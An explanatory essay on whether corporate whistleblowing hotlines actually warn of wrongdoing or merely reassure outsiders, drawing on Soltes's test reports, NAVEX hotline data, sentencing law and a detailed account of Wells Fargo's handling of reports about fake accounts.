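# Do formal channels for insider reports warn of danger or only reassure?

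## What a reporting channel is and how warning differs from reassurance

A reporting channel is an official route by which an insider can report wrongdoing or danger to someone whose job is to act on it. Insiders are people, including former staff and contractors, who learned of the problem through their work for the organisation. The most familiar channel is the company hotline. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018) describes it as a telephone, web or e-mail system that gathers reports centrally and sends each one to the department best able to handle it, such as the general counsel, internal audit or human resources.

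For more than thirty years, American officials have encouraged companies to set up hotlines, reasoning that employees often see trouble before auditors do. Critics say many employers want a hotline mainly to protect themselves from liability and never follow up on the reports. Outsiders have trouble settling the dispute because, on a company's website, a working hotline looks much like one that nobody answers.

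### The path of a report

Suppose a technician at a brake manufacturer sees that a colleague has copied last year's test results into this year's safety file. The technician first has to recognise this as a problem rather than a shortcut that managers have approved. The decision to report then depends on whether the technician knows of a channel, expects anyone to act, and fears retaliation, which is harm done to someone for making a report.

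Not every employee knows that a channel exists. Soltes recounts that when 21st Century Fox faced allegations that it had ignored a television host's conduct, the company pointed out that no employee had ever complained through its hotline. People familiar with the company replied that nobody there talked about having a hotline.

If the technician decides to report, the report must get through, and a dead phone line or a wrong web link can stop it. Someone at the receiving end then decides whether the report is admissible, meaning that it falls within the law or policy under which the channel may act. A hotline set up for accounting complaints might reject a report about brake tests. If the report is admissible, the recipient follows up by checking the allegation and dealing with whatever turns out to be true. Follow-up may lead to corrective action, which is a sanction, order, repair or change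 of plan made because of the report. Finally, the recipient may give the technician feedback about the follow-up and its result. Without feedback, the technician cannot tell whether managers repaired the safety file or threw the report away, and so cannot judge whether to take the matter elsewhere.

Losses along this path, called attrition, add up quickly. If four in five cases survive each of the five steps from deciding to report to correction, only about a third of the problems insiders notice are corrected. Some attrition is healthy, because some reports are mistaken and a good investigator drops them. Where and why reports are lost matters more than how many are lost.

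A channel can also work at one step and fail at the next, so a test of whether someone answers the calls can miss a failure to investigate them. Soltes quotes a forensic audit manager at ADT, a large American security-systems company, whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. Before 2014, the manager wrote, nobody adequately investigated the ones worth pursuing. One later inquiry found more than seven calls over two years about the same theft scheme. The scheme cost ADT over $100,000, and the manager estimated that properly investigating the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

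ADT's hotline was an internal channel, one run by or for the organisation that the report concerns. The people who receive an internal report know the business and can often fix a problem at once, but they may also answer to the managers who caused it. An external channel belongs to a public authority, which is independent of the organisation but can act only within its legal powers. Soltes notes that several US agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the tax authority, opened their own hotlines out of concern that companies' systems would miss misconduct or leave reports of it unaddressed. A leak to the press uses neither kind of channel. A journalist has no official duty to investigate and no power to order a repair, so a leak can work only through publicity. An insider may turn to the press after an official channel has failed, so a leak can be a sign of that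 failure.

### Two hypotheses

The warning hypothesis is that reports made through a channel change what the organisation or the regulator does, and do so early enough to matter. The reassurance hypothesis is that the channel only makes investors, judges, regulators and the public think better of the organisation, without changing its conduct.

Much of what companies publish about their hotlines is consistent with both warning and reassurance. A company could have a written policy, a training course and a poster in the canteen either way. Even the number of reports is ambiguous. A high count can mean that staff trust the channel or that the company has many problems, and a count of zero can mean that there are no problems or that nobody dares to report them. What managers do after a report is better evidence. If they changed a plan because of a report, before the harm occurred, that supports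 the warning hypothesis. Repeated reports of the same problem, with no action between them, count against it.

ADT's neglected calls show that its channel failed to warn, but they do not by themselves prove the reassurance hypothesis, because a neglected channel may not reassure anyone either. Showing reassurance also requires evidence that an outsider relied on the channel or that the company invited such reliance, as 21st Century Fox did when it cited the lack of calls to its hotline in its own defence.

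Both hypotheses can be true of the same channel, and which one holds may depend on the subject of the report. A harassment complaint usually names one person and falls under a written rule, and personnel departments handle such cases routinely. Acting on it rarely threatens the business. A report that the company's main product is dangerous may require a very expensive delay, and may rest on a technical judgment that senior people have already rejected. Soltes, who sent invented reports to nearly 250 firms, found that the speed and length of the replies depended more on the type of allegation than on the firm. The allegations concerned falsified accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination, and none involved a physical hazard. A good record built mostly on personnel complaints is therefore weak evidence of how the same office would treat a grave danger.

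### Symbolic compliance

*Institutionalized Organizations*, by the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), gives the classic explanation of why an organisation would pay for a channel that does little. It proposes that many formal structures reflect what a society believes a proper organisation should have. Meyer and Rowan called these beliefs myths, meaning that people take them for granted whether or not they are accurate. Other theories of the time held that organisations have departments and procedures because these coordinate work efficiently, but field research kept finding that staff broke rules and managers left decisions unimplemented. According to Meyer and Rowan, an organisation that adopts the expected structure gains legitimacy and resources, whatever the structure does for the work. For example, a company needs a No Smoking sign to avoid a charge of negligence, even if nobody enforces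 it.

The expected structure and the daily work often conflict, and organisations cope by keeping the structure while letting practice differ from it, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Inspection would expose the gap, so managers keep evaluation to a minimum and count activity instead of results. Hospitals, in their account, record treatment and try to ignore cure rates. Outside bodies such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees go along with this because they also find it easier to accept a structure at face value than to inspect it.

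Applied to hotlines, the theory predicts that companies will report calls received and staff trained, and say little about problems corrected. It also predicts more decoupling where results are hard to appraise, which is a problem for any channel meant to prevent disasters, since its best result is an accident that never happens. But the 1977 article is theoretical, with illustrations mostly from schools, hospitals and businesses, and it has no data on hotlines. Meyer and Rowan thought that participants mostly act in good faith, and that this good faith can lead people to make things work behind the scenes. A hotline can therefore be a case of symbolic compliance, the adoption of a required structure for appearance while daily practice stays the same, even if the compliance officer sincerely believes in it.

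Vague laws make this easier. Lauren Edelman's 1992 article, summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, uses the US Civil Rights Act as its example. Congress banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, and left employers to work out what it meant and measure their own compliance.

In 2003 the law professor Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, used this line of thought to criticise the legal rewards for compliance programmes. Krawiec argued that the outward signs of an effective programme are easy to copy, while judges and regulators struggle to tell whether a programme really works, especially after something has gone wrong. A firm might prefer a programme that only looks effective, Krawiec argued, because breaking the law can be profitable if penalties are low or detection is patchy, or because managers may pocket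 the gains from misconduct while shareholders bear most of the losses. Krawiec accepted that most managers are no doubt sincere about preventing violations, but argued that sincere firms must buy the same expensive programmes to look no worse than the rest.

### What the law gives in return for a hotline

The rewards Krawiec had in mind grew out of a scandal in the mid-1980s, when an insider exposed overbilling and kickbacks among US defence contractors. Fifty-five contractors then agreed to adopt ethics codes and to give employees a hotline or similar channel. According to Krawiec, they did this largely to fend off federal regulators, and largely succeeded. Their representatives later testified before the US Sentencing Commission, which writes sentencing rules for federal judges. In 1991 the Commission introduced rules for convicted organisations that closely resembled the contractors' agreement.

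To earn sentencing credit for an effective compliance programme under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), an organisation must "have and publicize a system" through which employees and agents can report crime without fear of retaliation. A hotline alone is not enough. The organisation must also train its people, monitor their conduct, evaluate the programme periodically and respond reasonably to any crime it detects.

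A judge sets a base fine and multiplies it by a number between 0.05 and 4 that depends on a culpability score. The score starts at 5 points, and the credit for an effective programme takes off 3. Krawiec calculated that, without aggravating factors, this credit cuts the fine by up to 60 percent, so a $10 million fine could fall to $4 million.

The Commission did try to deny credit to cosmetic programmes. A company forfeits the 3 points if it unreasonably delays telling the authorities about the offence. It normally also forfeits them if a senior manager took part in the offence, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it. To keep the credit despite such a manager, the company must meet conditions that come close to a legal definition of a channel that warns. Among other things, it must show that its programme detected the offence before outsiders did or were likely to, and that it reported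 the offence promptly.

Judges rarely grant the credit. Of the 4,946 organisations sentenced in the thirty years to 2021, 11 received it, according to *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022). Nearly 90 percent of those sentenced had no compliance programme. In fiscal year 2025, judges are known to have worked out fines under these rules for 36 organisations, one of which had an effective programme, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*.

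A hotline may still help a company in ways the sentencing figures miss. About 70 percent of the organisations in the thirty-year count had fewer than 50 employees, so the count is weak evidence about large corporations. More important, Soltes points out that federal prosecutors also consider a company's hotline when they decide whether and how to bring charges. A company that avoids charges never enters the sentencing statistics. Companies seem to respond to the incentive. Krawiec cites a survey from 2000 in which 53 percent of ethics officers' organisations named the sentencing rules as a strong influence on their commitment to ethics.

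Companies listed on US stock exchanges must have a reporting channel. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron. The resulting provision, in *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the U.S. Code, requires the audit committee of a company's board to set up procedures for the "receipt, retention, and treatment" of complaints about accounting and auditing. The committee must also give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise such concerns. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* requires the exchanges to refuse listing to any company that fails these requirements.

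Despite the severe penalty, the duty is loosely defined. The law firm Faegre Baker Daniels (2003) advised clients that the SEC had prescribed no specific procedures and wanted companies to have flexibility. Soltes adds that neither auditors nor regulators have traditionally checked whether hotlines work. The company therefore decides for itself what compliance means, as Edelman described. The duty is also narrow, since it would cover a falsified ledger but not the technician's falsified brake tests unless they affected the accounts.

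### What managers gain by listening

Companies nevertheless have a commercial reason to want a channel that works, since managers who hear of a problem first can deal with it while it is small. Soltes cites 2016 figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, in which tips brought nearly 40 percent of cases to light. Frauds revealed by a tip had lasted a median of 17 months, compared with 24 for those that external auditors caught and 36 for those that law enforcement caught. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of tips, since the frauds that colleagues notice may be easier to spot, and not every tip comes through a hotline. Still, a working hotline can prevent losses like ADT's $100,000.

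The sentencing rules add to this motive. A company gets 5 points off its score if it reports its own crime before there is a threat of exposure, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility. That is a larger reduction than it gets for having a compliance programme. It can report the crime that early only if someone inside has told its managers in time.

How widely the argument holds depends on who profits from the problem. An employee who steals from ADT harms the company, so its managers have good reason to want the call. If the reported practice brings in revenue or earns the managers their bonuses, they do not want early news of it, and Krawiec's second reason applies. This suggests that internal channels work best against wrongs done to the company and worst against wrongs or dangers that benefit it.

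The question is harder to answer for artificial intelligence. Only a few companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable models, so no researcher can compare hundreds of them as Soltes compared firms. Within each company, few people may know of a particular danger, and the details that make a report credible can also reveal who sent it, even on an anonymous line. Some dangers may not involve breaking any law, so an engineer might correctly report that a model is unsafe to release to an official who has no rule to enforce and no power to open an inquiry.

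## Company hotlines, examined by test reports and by their own records

Thousands of companies have hotlines, so researchers can compare many of them. Soltes sent hotlines invented reports, called test reports, to see whether and how they responded. Other researchers have used hotline vendors' records of real reports. Test reports show what an insider would encounter at the start of the path described above, while the records show more about how cases end.

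### Four invented inquiries

Soltes randomly selected 250 American companies from two stock indexes of large and medium-sized firms. Their average market value was about $32 billion. Companies of that size are more likely than smaller ones to have a dedicated compliance department, so the results probably make hotlines in general look better than they are. Even so, 27 percent of the sample had at least one publicly disclosed regulatory violation in the previous three years.

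To make the inquiries pass for real ones, Soltes based them on trade magazines and press reports, then showed them to experienced compliance officers. The officers found the first versions too precise and too well formatted, so the final texts were more casual. In the bribery inquiry, a city council member wanted to use the company's car park for a child's school, and the sender worried because the council member could influence zoning decisions that affected the company. The accounting inquiry described invoices being held back and left it unclear whether this distorted the accounts or only delayed payment. In the harassment inquiry, the sender had seen a photograph of a colleague with a swastika sign at a neo-Nazi rally and was afraid to work with that person. In the discrimination inquiry, a manager was assigning a client's account to the staff who drank with the client, and the sender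 did not drink for religious reasons.

Each inquiry was a request for guidance. Soltes chose this form partly because companies usually handle plain allegations privately, whereas a question calls for an answer. The university's lawyers had also warned of liability if a company spent money investigating something that had never happened. Soltes therefore left out the details that a costly investigation would need, and agreed not to name the companies.

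Soltes had meant to test the phone lines too, but dropped them after a pilot. The operators recorded the story so inconsistently that no two companies would have received the same report, and an unusual number of calls were cut off. On one company's line this happened twice, after 11 and 13 minutes, both times while the operator was looking for the PIN the caller would need to follow up. Soltes could not tell whether this was a coincidence. He sent the four inquiries only through web forms and e-mail, so each reached between 152 and 164 of the 250 companies.

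### Obstacles and discouragement

Soltes also checked whether the advertised phone, web and e-mail channels worked. At 49 companies, or 20 percent of the sample, at least one channel presented an obstacle. The true share may be higher, because Soltes could not test another 19 companies, some of which kept their hotline contact details behind a staff login.

The most common of the 53 obstacles, with 20 cases, was a link to a hotline vendor's general page. Insiders who rang the number there would be told to ask their own company where to report. Another 13 obstacles were incomplete or non-functioning websites, and only 2 were disconnected phone lines. One company's e-mail address for anonymous reports accepted messages only from identifiable company accounts. At another company, an employee answered the hotline and told Soltes it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to ring back, apologise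 and offer to take an anonymous report.

Soltes estimated from each company's characteristics how likely it was to have weak internal controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. Hotlines had more obstacles at companies with *stronger* predicted controls. If companies kept hotlines purely for show, one would expect the opposite, with the broken ones at the companies with the most to hide. Soltes suggests that hotlines at companies with stronger controls may get fewer calls, so nobody notices a fault, and that many hotlines probably worked well at first and then decayed. This looks like the gap between structure and practice that Meyer and Rowan described, produced by neglect rather than by any plan to deceive.

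Companies with recent criminal convictions also tended to have more obstacles, which is harder to explain by neglect because a conviction normally brings a review of the compliance programme. However, the link was statistically weak, and it disappeared when Soltes counted only faults serious enough to block a report.

The results on anonymity are more worrying. In their codes of conduct, 33 companies (13 percent) discouraged anonymous reports, for example by warning that they might be impossible to investigate thoroughly. Companies with weaker predicted controls were more likely to do this, as were repeat violators. A company with three recent violations had an estimated 17 percent chance of discouraging anonymity, against 10 percent for a company with one. Companies may reasonably prefer named reports because they are quicker and cheaper to check. But fear of retaliation keeps many insiders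 silent, and the companies most in need of warnings were more likely to discourage the anonymity that helps protect insiders.

### What the replies showed

Companies closed or left unanswered 64 of the 638 inquiries, or 10 percent, within the two weeks that Soltes allowed. The first reply took just under five days on average. The harassment and discrimination inquiries went unanswered slightly more often than the accounting one, but the difference could easily be chance.

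The journal version, *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), has the same main figures for obstacles and late replies, but its abstract is less favorable to companies. The 2018 abstract concluded that critics overstate how often companies disregard allegations. The 2020 abstract omits that conclusion and the finding on anonymity, and reports only that about a tenth of companies failed to respond in time.

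Most replies asked for more information. Of the 46 companies that gave a ruling on the car park straight away, slightly more than half saw no objection, while one of the others said that its anti-bribery and lobbying policies specifically prohibited the favour. Companies also disagreed about the invoices. One replied that leaving invoices out of the period in which they arrive is a form of financial fraud, and another that there was nothing wrong with this as long as the accounts reflected the debt. Replies signed by a named person had an estimated 18 percent chance of treating the matter as serious, compared with 4 percent for unsigned replies. The company's size, age and record explained very little. Whether an insider is taken seriously may therefore depend on who happens to open the message.

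Two companies referred the invoice inquiry to human resources, treating it as a personnel complaint. They were exceptions, but they show how an office that mostly handles such complaints can misread other kinds of reports.

Soltes sent nothing after his first message, so he rarely learned how a case ended. A few companies volunteered that they had acted. One had consulted its chief financial officer, and another had hired outside forensic experts, much as the university's lawyers had feared. In most cases, a reply proves only that someone read the message. ADT's hotline might well have passed such a test, but its investigators did not communicate with other departments, which helps explain why nobody connected the repeated calls about one theft scheme. Wells Fargo's officers did nothing about numerous hotline reports of fraudulent customer accounts.

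Real insiders often learn no more than Soltes did. Several companies wrote that they would not share the outcome of an investigation, and one explained that it could not discuss disciplinary action against another employee. Privacy and the risk of a lawsuit are legitimate reasons to withhold this information, but the insider still does not know what came of the report.

The study rules out the simplest version of the reassurance hypothesis, that nobody answers the hotline, at least for most large companies and for reports that get through. Companies could still answer promptly and change nothing. Soltes recommends that prosecutors have the FBI test a company's hotline in the same way before deciding on charges, rather than accept the company's own evidence. An outside body could also test the channels at AI developers this way.

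### What people report

Outside vendors ran more than 90 percent of the phone hotlines in Soltes's sample, and two of them, NAVEX and Convercent, ran about as large a share of the web forms. So NAVEX holds records of what insiders report at thousands of organisations. With its permission, the accounting researchers Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million of these reports, from more than 1,000 listed US companies, for *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020).

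Personnel matters such as harassment, discrimination and breaches of staff policy accounted for 54.9 percent of the reports. Business integrity, including bribery and falsified records, made up 15.7 percent, misuse of company assets 11.8 percent and workplace safety 8.1 percent. Congress required listed companies to have these channels for reports about accounting, which made up 0.7 percent of the total. There were roughly 14,000 accounting reports, or about 14 per company over some fifteen years.

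One accounting report can matter more than many complaints about shift rotas, so these reports may be important despite their small share. The researchers could not tell how serious each one was because NAVEX, to protect the people involved, withheld everything that reporters had written in their own words. A report of systematic fraud and a report of a mislabelled receipt therefore look much the same in the data. Stubben and Welch also found that the share of accounting reports fell after 2010, when Congress began to offer financial rewards for reports to outside authorities. Some insiders with valuable information may have gone to the regulator instead, though the share would also fall if other kinds of report grew faster.

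### How companies say the cases end

The most recent figures come from NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports made in 2025 at 4,052 organisations. No other vendor's published data come close in size; *2026 State of Ethics Hotlines Report* (2026), from NAVEX's competitor Mitratech, draws on 49,189 reports. NAVEX sells hotlines and case-management software, and the benchmark is partly an advertisement for them. It also leaves out organisations that received fewer than ten reports in the year, which makes the statistics steadier but excludes the unused hotlines that a sceptic would most want to count.

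The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, the highest figure NAVEX has recorded. The rate was 0.3 at the tenth percentile and 13.6 at the ninetieth. Part of this variation comes from what organisations count. Those that logged only reports made by phone or web had a median of 1.06, while those that also logged concerns raised in person, by e-mail or in other ways had a median of 2.36. A company can therefore greatly increase its report count by logging more channels, even if no more employees speak up.

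A more informative measure is the substantiation rate, the share of closed reports that investigators found wholly or partly true. NAVEX's median was 44 percent in 2025, two points below the previous year's record. The rate leaves out cases that closed for lack of information, and it depends on companies judging complaints against themselves. Individual companies can be far from the median. At the food company Nestlé, according to McGraw Hill's *Whistleblower Hotlines Become Big Business in Corporate America* (2025), employees made more than 3,000 reports in one year, and the company substantiated about 20 percent. More than 100 people left as a result. An anonymous tip also led to the removal of Nestlé's chief executive in 2025.

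Reports from people who gave their names had a median substantiation rate of 50 percent, against 34 percent for anonymous ones. This lends some support to the companies in Soltes's sample that asked callers to identify themselves. But a third of anonymous reports were still found to be at least partly right, and some of the gap may exist because investigators' questions went unanswered. Anonymous reporters can log back in to reply, but at the median organisation only 31 percent did so.

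Investigators confirmed 64 percent of health and safety reports and 83 percent of those about an imminent threat to people, animals or property, compared with 45 percent for harassment and 32 percent for discrimination. For product quality and safety, the category closest to the technician's falsified brake tests, the rate was 69 percent. These figures somewhat ease the earlier worry that a record built on personnel complaints reveals little about how a channel handles danger. However, they mostly concern hazards that an investigator can inspect, such as a spilled chemical, which are easier to confirm than a claim that senior engineers have misjudged the safety of the company's main product.

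Confirming a report is also different from acting on it. Companies took no action in 13.7 percent of the cases they had substantiated, a five-year low for NAVEX's customers. If that share applied equally to every organisation, a little under four in ten of the reports that investigators decided would have led to some action. The proportion varied a good deal with the subject, as the outcomes of substantiated reports in 2025 show:

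| Subject of report | No action | Policy change | Discipline | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of company assets | 6.2% | 2.3% | 33.5% | 41.9% |
| Workplace conduct | 10.5% | 5.5% | 42.6% | 19.5% |
| Accounting and auditing | 10.9% | 7.3% | 25.8% | 28.8% |
| Business integrity | 16.9% | 8.6% | 24.3% | 9.3% |
| Environment, health and safety | 22.4% | 12.1% | 20.0% | 13.5% |

(The remaining cases ended in training, referral to another department or some other outcome.)

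This roughly fits the idea that internal channels work best against wrongs done to the company. Employees who misused its assets usually lost their jobs or faced discipline. Companies were more than three times as likely to do nothing about a confirmed environmental, health or safety problem as about confirmed misuse of assets. A hazard often has no culprit to punish, and someone may have fixed it before the case closed, which could explain part of the difference. Safety reports also led to a change of policy more often than any other kind in the table. The accounting figures fit less well. False accounts can benefit managers, yet companies seldom ignored a confirmed report of them. Many of those cases may have involved junior staff, but NAVEX does not give the rank of the people accused.

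Organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees were the most passive, taking no action on 35.9 percent of substantiated reports, even though they substantiated more than organisations of any other size. Inaction also varied by region. In Asia-Pacific, NAVEX counted no action in 24.5 percent of substantiated cases. Such inaction may do harm. Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, warn that a reporting system without proper punishment for misconduct might make matters worse.

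The median case took 28 days to close, a week longer than in 2024. Bribery cases took 68 days. Speed is an unreliable sign of quality, though. NAVEX warns that a case marked closed on the day it arrived has often only moved to another department, where it is still under investigation. The compliance office then loses track of it, as ADT did with its theft reports.

Only 16 percent of retaliation complaints in the benchmark were substantiated, by far the lowest rate of any category. Some of the rest were surely mistaken, and a manager's motive for a bad performance review is hard to prove. But to substantiate a retaliation complaint, the company would also have to admit that its own channel had exposed someone to harm. The figure doesn't show how much each of these reasons contributes to the low rate.

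### Whether reports prevent lawsuits

The companies reported all these outcomes themselves. Stubben and Welch sought an outside measure by comparing hotline use with later lawsuits and government fines. If many reports mean that a company is in trouble, the companies with the busiest hotlines should end up in court most often. If reports help managers fix problems early, those companies should end up in court less.

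They found the second pattern. In the journal article, companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller fines and fewer material lawsuits, meaning those large enough to matter to investors. Stubben and Welch (2018) had earlier published effect sizes in *Harvard Business Review*, based on 1.2 million reports. They measured use by the number of reports, the detail in them and how often managers opened them. A company one standard deviation above the average in use, which is clearly but not exceptionally high, had 3.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9 percent less in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9 and 20.4 percent. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, a summary of the 2018 draft, gives one-year figures of 3.8 and 9.1 percent, so the estimates changed little between versions.

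The effect on the number of lawsuits is modest. If companies with average hotline use face 100 lawsuits over three years, comparable companies with busier hotlines would face about 93.

Welch and Stubben (2020) concluded in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* that more reports are a good thing and that managers use them to deal with problems early. Compliance officers had told them that many executive teams aim for zero reports, which a company can easily achieve by never mentioning the hotline. The finding is good evidence against treating a busy hotline as a sign of a bad company, but much weaker evidence that the reports themselves prevented the lawsuits.

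An obvious alternative explanation is that well-run companies both receive more reports and face fewer lawsuits. Stubben and Welch's results make this plausible. The companies that used their hotlines most were older and more profitable. Those with fast growth, managers well protected from shareholders, or signs of misstated earnings used them less. Each of these traits could affect a company's legal costs independently of its hotline. The researchers adjusted for related variables, but databases don't record traits such as a chief executive's honesty. Even the report count may partly measure good management, since careful companies are more likely to log the concerns that employees raise in person. Comparing reports with *later* lawsuits makes it less likely that the lawsuits drove the reporting, but traits that persist from year to year could still explain both.

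One pattern in the data favours the causal explanation. Second-hand reports, in which an employee passes on what someone else saw, were more strongly linked to avoiding lawsuits and fines than first-hand ones. Welch and Stubben explain that first-hand reports are often minor and self-interested, such as a complaint about a broken thermostat, while second-hand reports more often accuse a colleague of something serious. It is not clear why the more useful kind of report should predict better results if the number of reports were merely a symptom of good morale. But perhaps only employees who trust their managers will pass on a rumour of embezzlement, in which case second-hand reports are just a better gauge of trust. A company with many sites could test the two explanations by promoting its hotline at a randomly chosen half of them and comparing the outcomes.

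The data also call for some caution because NAVEX, which supplied the reports, profits if executives believe that a busy hotline saves money. *Advantages of a Whistleblower Reporting System*, by the compliance commentator Fox, names NAVEX as the sponsor of a podcast series in which Welch discussed the findings. This is more a reason to be wary of the publicity than of the calculations. The article was reviewed at a leading accounting journal, and the data on fines came from Good Jobs First, which does not sell hotlines. The larger limitation is that every company in the sample was a NAVEX customer, so the study cannot compare companies that have a hotline with companies that do not.

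Even proof that busier hotlines reduce lawsuits and fines would not show that they reduce harm, because lawsuits and fines measure only what a company paid. An early report about a dangerous product gives managers time to withdraw it, but also time to settle quietly with the first victims, which could keep the company out of court while the product stayed on sale. Stubben and Welch found that companies with busier hotlines had no more reports to outside authorities than other companies. They infer that these companies do not have more or worse problems, but the finding is also consistent with hotlines keeping some serious problems inside the company.

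## Wells Fargo: reports that reached the company and its regulator

Hotline statistics rarely show what managers did with a particular warning. At Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, however, investigators later traced staff reports from the branches to the board and the federal regulator. They did so only because the bank's failures were so serious, which means the case cannot be used to estimate how often channels fail. But it shows how a channel can fail even when staff use it heavily and investigators confirm their reports.

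The fullest account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned from the law firm Shearman & Sterling. The firm's lawyers interviewed 100 people. The directors were partly judging themselves. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) notes that the directors published the report two weeks before the shareholders' meeting, and that the adviser ISS had recommended votes against all four directors in charge of it. Their findings about the board therefore deserve more suspicion than their case counts, which a consulting firm took from the bank's database.

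### Sales goals and false accounts

Wells Fargo's branch division, the Community Bank, measured success by how many products, such as checking accounts and credit cards, it sold to each household. It aimed for eight, under the slogan "Going for Gr-Eight". Managers called the yearly goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Managers ranked branches by sales every day, and many employees believed they would lose their jobs if they fell short.

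Some employees met their goals by opening accounts that customers had not requested. An empty account might not count, so some also moved a customer's money into the new account without permission, which the bank called simulated funding. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* puts the number of unauthorised accounts at up to 2.1 million. This is an upper estimate because some of the roughly 1.5 million deposit accounts that consultants flagged as possible simulated funding may have been genuine.

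The false accounts also added to the pressure, because managers set each year's goals above the previous year's sales. A branch that had cheated one year had to sell or invent even more the next.

### What staff reported

The bank's investigators noticed the problem by 2002. Cases of "gaming", which meant faking or manipulating sales to earn pay or meet goals, rose from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. That year the bank set up its hotline, the EthicsLine.

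The bank logged 288 allegations of sales misconduct in the second quarter of 2007 and 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. It had grown, but allegations per employee still nearly tripled. The counts include reports from all sources, and some of the alleged offences, such as crediting one employee's sale to another, did not affect customers. The largest category, with 39 percent of allegations from 2008 onwards, was selling or opening a product without the customer's consent.

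Some employees wrote directly to executives and told them the cause of the misconduct. The *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition*, filed against five former executives in January 2020 by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks, quotes several such letters. In 2012 an employee wrote to Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the Community Bank, and to the bank's general counsel that senior managers were at fault because they had raised the goals to the "must cheat to achieve" level. The employee therefore did not want any branch or region investigated.

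### Hundreds of separate cases

By the usual hotline statistics, the bank handled these reports well. In late 2015 an officer told directors that investigators were confirming fraud or a policy violation in 75 percent of sales cases, well above NAVEX's median of 44 percent for reports of all kinds. In 2009 the EthicsLine brought in 667 cases about sales, and 242 employees resigned or lost their jobs as a result, according to *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities* (2020), an audit of the OCC by the Treasury Department's inspector general. Wells Fargo's officers fired people over the reports but left the sales goals in place, so Soltes's remark that they did nothing is too simple.

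The bank treated each report as an accusation against one employee. Investigators checked it, the employee left if it was true, and the case closed. Each department then saw only its own part of the problem:

- Human resources had records of the dismissals but no means of combining them to show a pattern.
- The lawyers looked at the cost of lawsuits by dismissed staff, which was small.
- The auditors rated the controls "Effective" in December 2013 because the bank was finding offenders and firing them. They did not ask why there were so many.

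A recipient who treats every report as a question about one person can answer each one correctly and still miss their common cause.

In August 2004, a manager in the investigations department put the cases together in a report, which concluded that employees felt unable to meet their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. The manager recommended reducing or dropping the goals and no longer threatening to fire people who missed them. Two other banks had changed their sales incentives and then needed to fire far fewer people. The report reached the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and personnel managers in the Community Bank, but the directors' lawyers found no evidence that anyone sent it higher. A memorandum to Tolstedt that December about the same task force's work left out the report's contents.

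The totals reassured executives who later saw them. In November 2013 the chief executive, John Stumpf, learned that the bank was firing about 1 percent of Community Bank staff each year for sales violations, and he concluded that the other 99 percent were behaving properly. But the figure counted only the employees the bank caught in a single year. In its charges, the OCC alleged that about 30,000 employees a month showed signs of simulated funding when the bank resumed automated monitoring in July 2014. The monitoring team referred an average of three a month for investigation. The signs did not prove cheating, but with such a high threshold for investigation, the number of dismissals revealed very little about how much cheating occurred.

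The board's position is more disputed. The OCC's internal *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) found that since 2005 the board had received regular reports showing sales violations as the largest source of EthicsLine cases and dismissals. The Wells Fargo directors replied, in effect, that the numbers were in long packages for the audit committee, alongside embezzlement and expense fraud, and that managers did not list sales practices as a noteworthy risk until February 2014. Both accounts can be true, but a director who read the packages could have asked why sales violations were repeatedly the largest category.

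By 2015 managers were also withholding information from the board. Its risk committee asked how many people the bank had fired for sales violations. In May of that year managers told the committee of 230 dismissals from one investigation, although the bank's investigators had counted 1,229 departures in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. An earlier draft of the presentation had included the 1 percent figure, but Community Bank managers and lawyers removed it during a phone call. The directors say they first learned the total, about 5,300 dismissals since 2011, from the September 2016 settlement.

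It is less clear what happened to the people who reported. The directors' lawyers had found no pattern of retaliation when they published, but their review was limited and unfinished. They had read 10 case files and approached 11 former employees, three of whom agreed to talk. The bank's outside employment lawyers examined the files of 885 other employees who had either given their names to the EthicsLine and faced discipline within a year, or told the press that the bank retaliated against them. The lawyers flagged eight files as raising concerns. Some of the callers may well have deserved discipline, but a review by lawyers working for the accused employer is weak evidence of whether the bank retaliated.

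Staff had reason to keep quiet and cheat even without retaliation. The OCC alleged that the bank fired about 8,520 people for poor sales between 2011 and the third quarter of 2016. The bank fired fewer people, 5,300, for sales violations over nearly the same period.

### The regulator and the 700 complaints

OCC examiners also received the EthicsLine figures. The agency's review confirms that on January 13, 2010, examiners asked Tolstedt about 700 whistleblower complaints of gaming. The figure of 700 seems approximate. According to the Treasury OIG, an examiner had seen a count of 521 in December 2009, the bank's total for 2009 was 667, and 707 cases were awaiting resolution in mid-2010. All of these complaints went to the bank's internal channel, not to the OCC.

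Tolstedt answered that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank then investigated and dealt with. She added that branches capped incentive pay at 10 to 20 percent of an employee's total cash pay. Her first answer was plausible, but such a culture should increase reports of every kind, so it does not explain why gaming was a leading complaint. The pay cap was irrelevant if employees were cheating to keep their jobs, as the bank's investigator had concluded in 2004.

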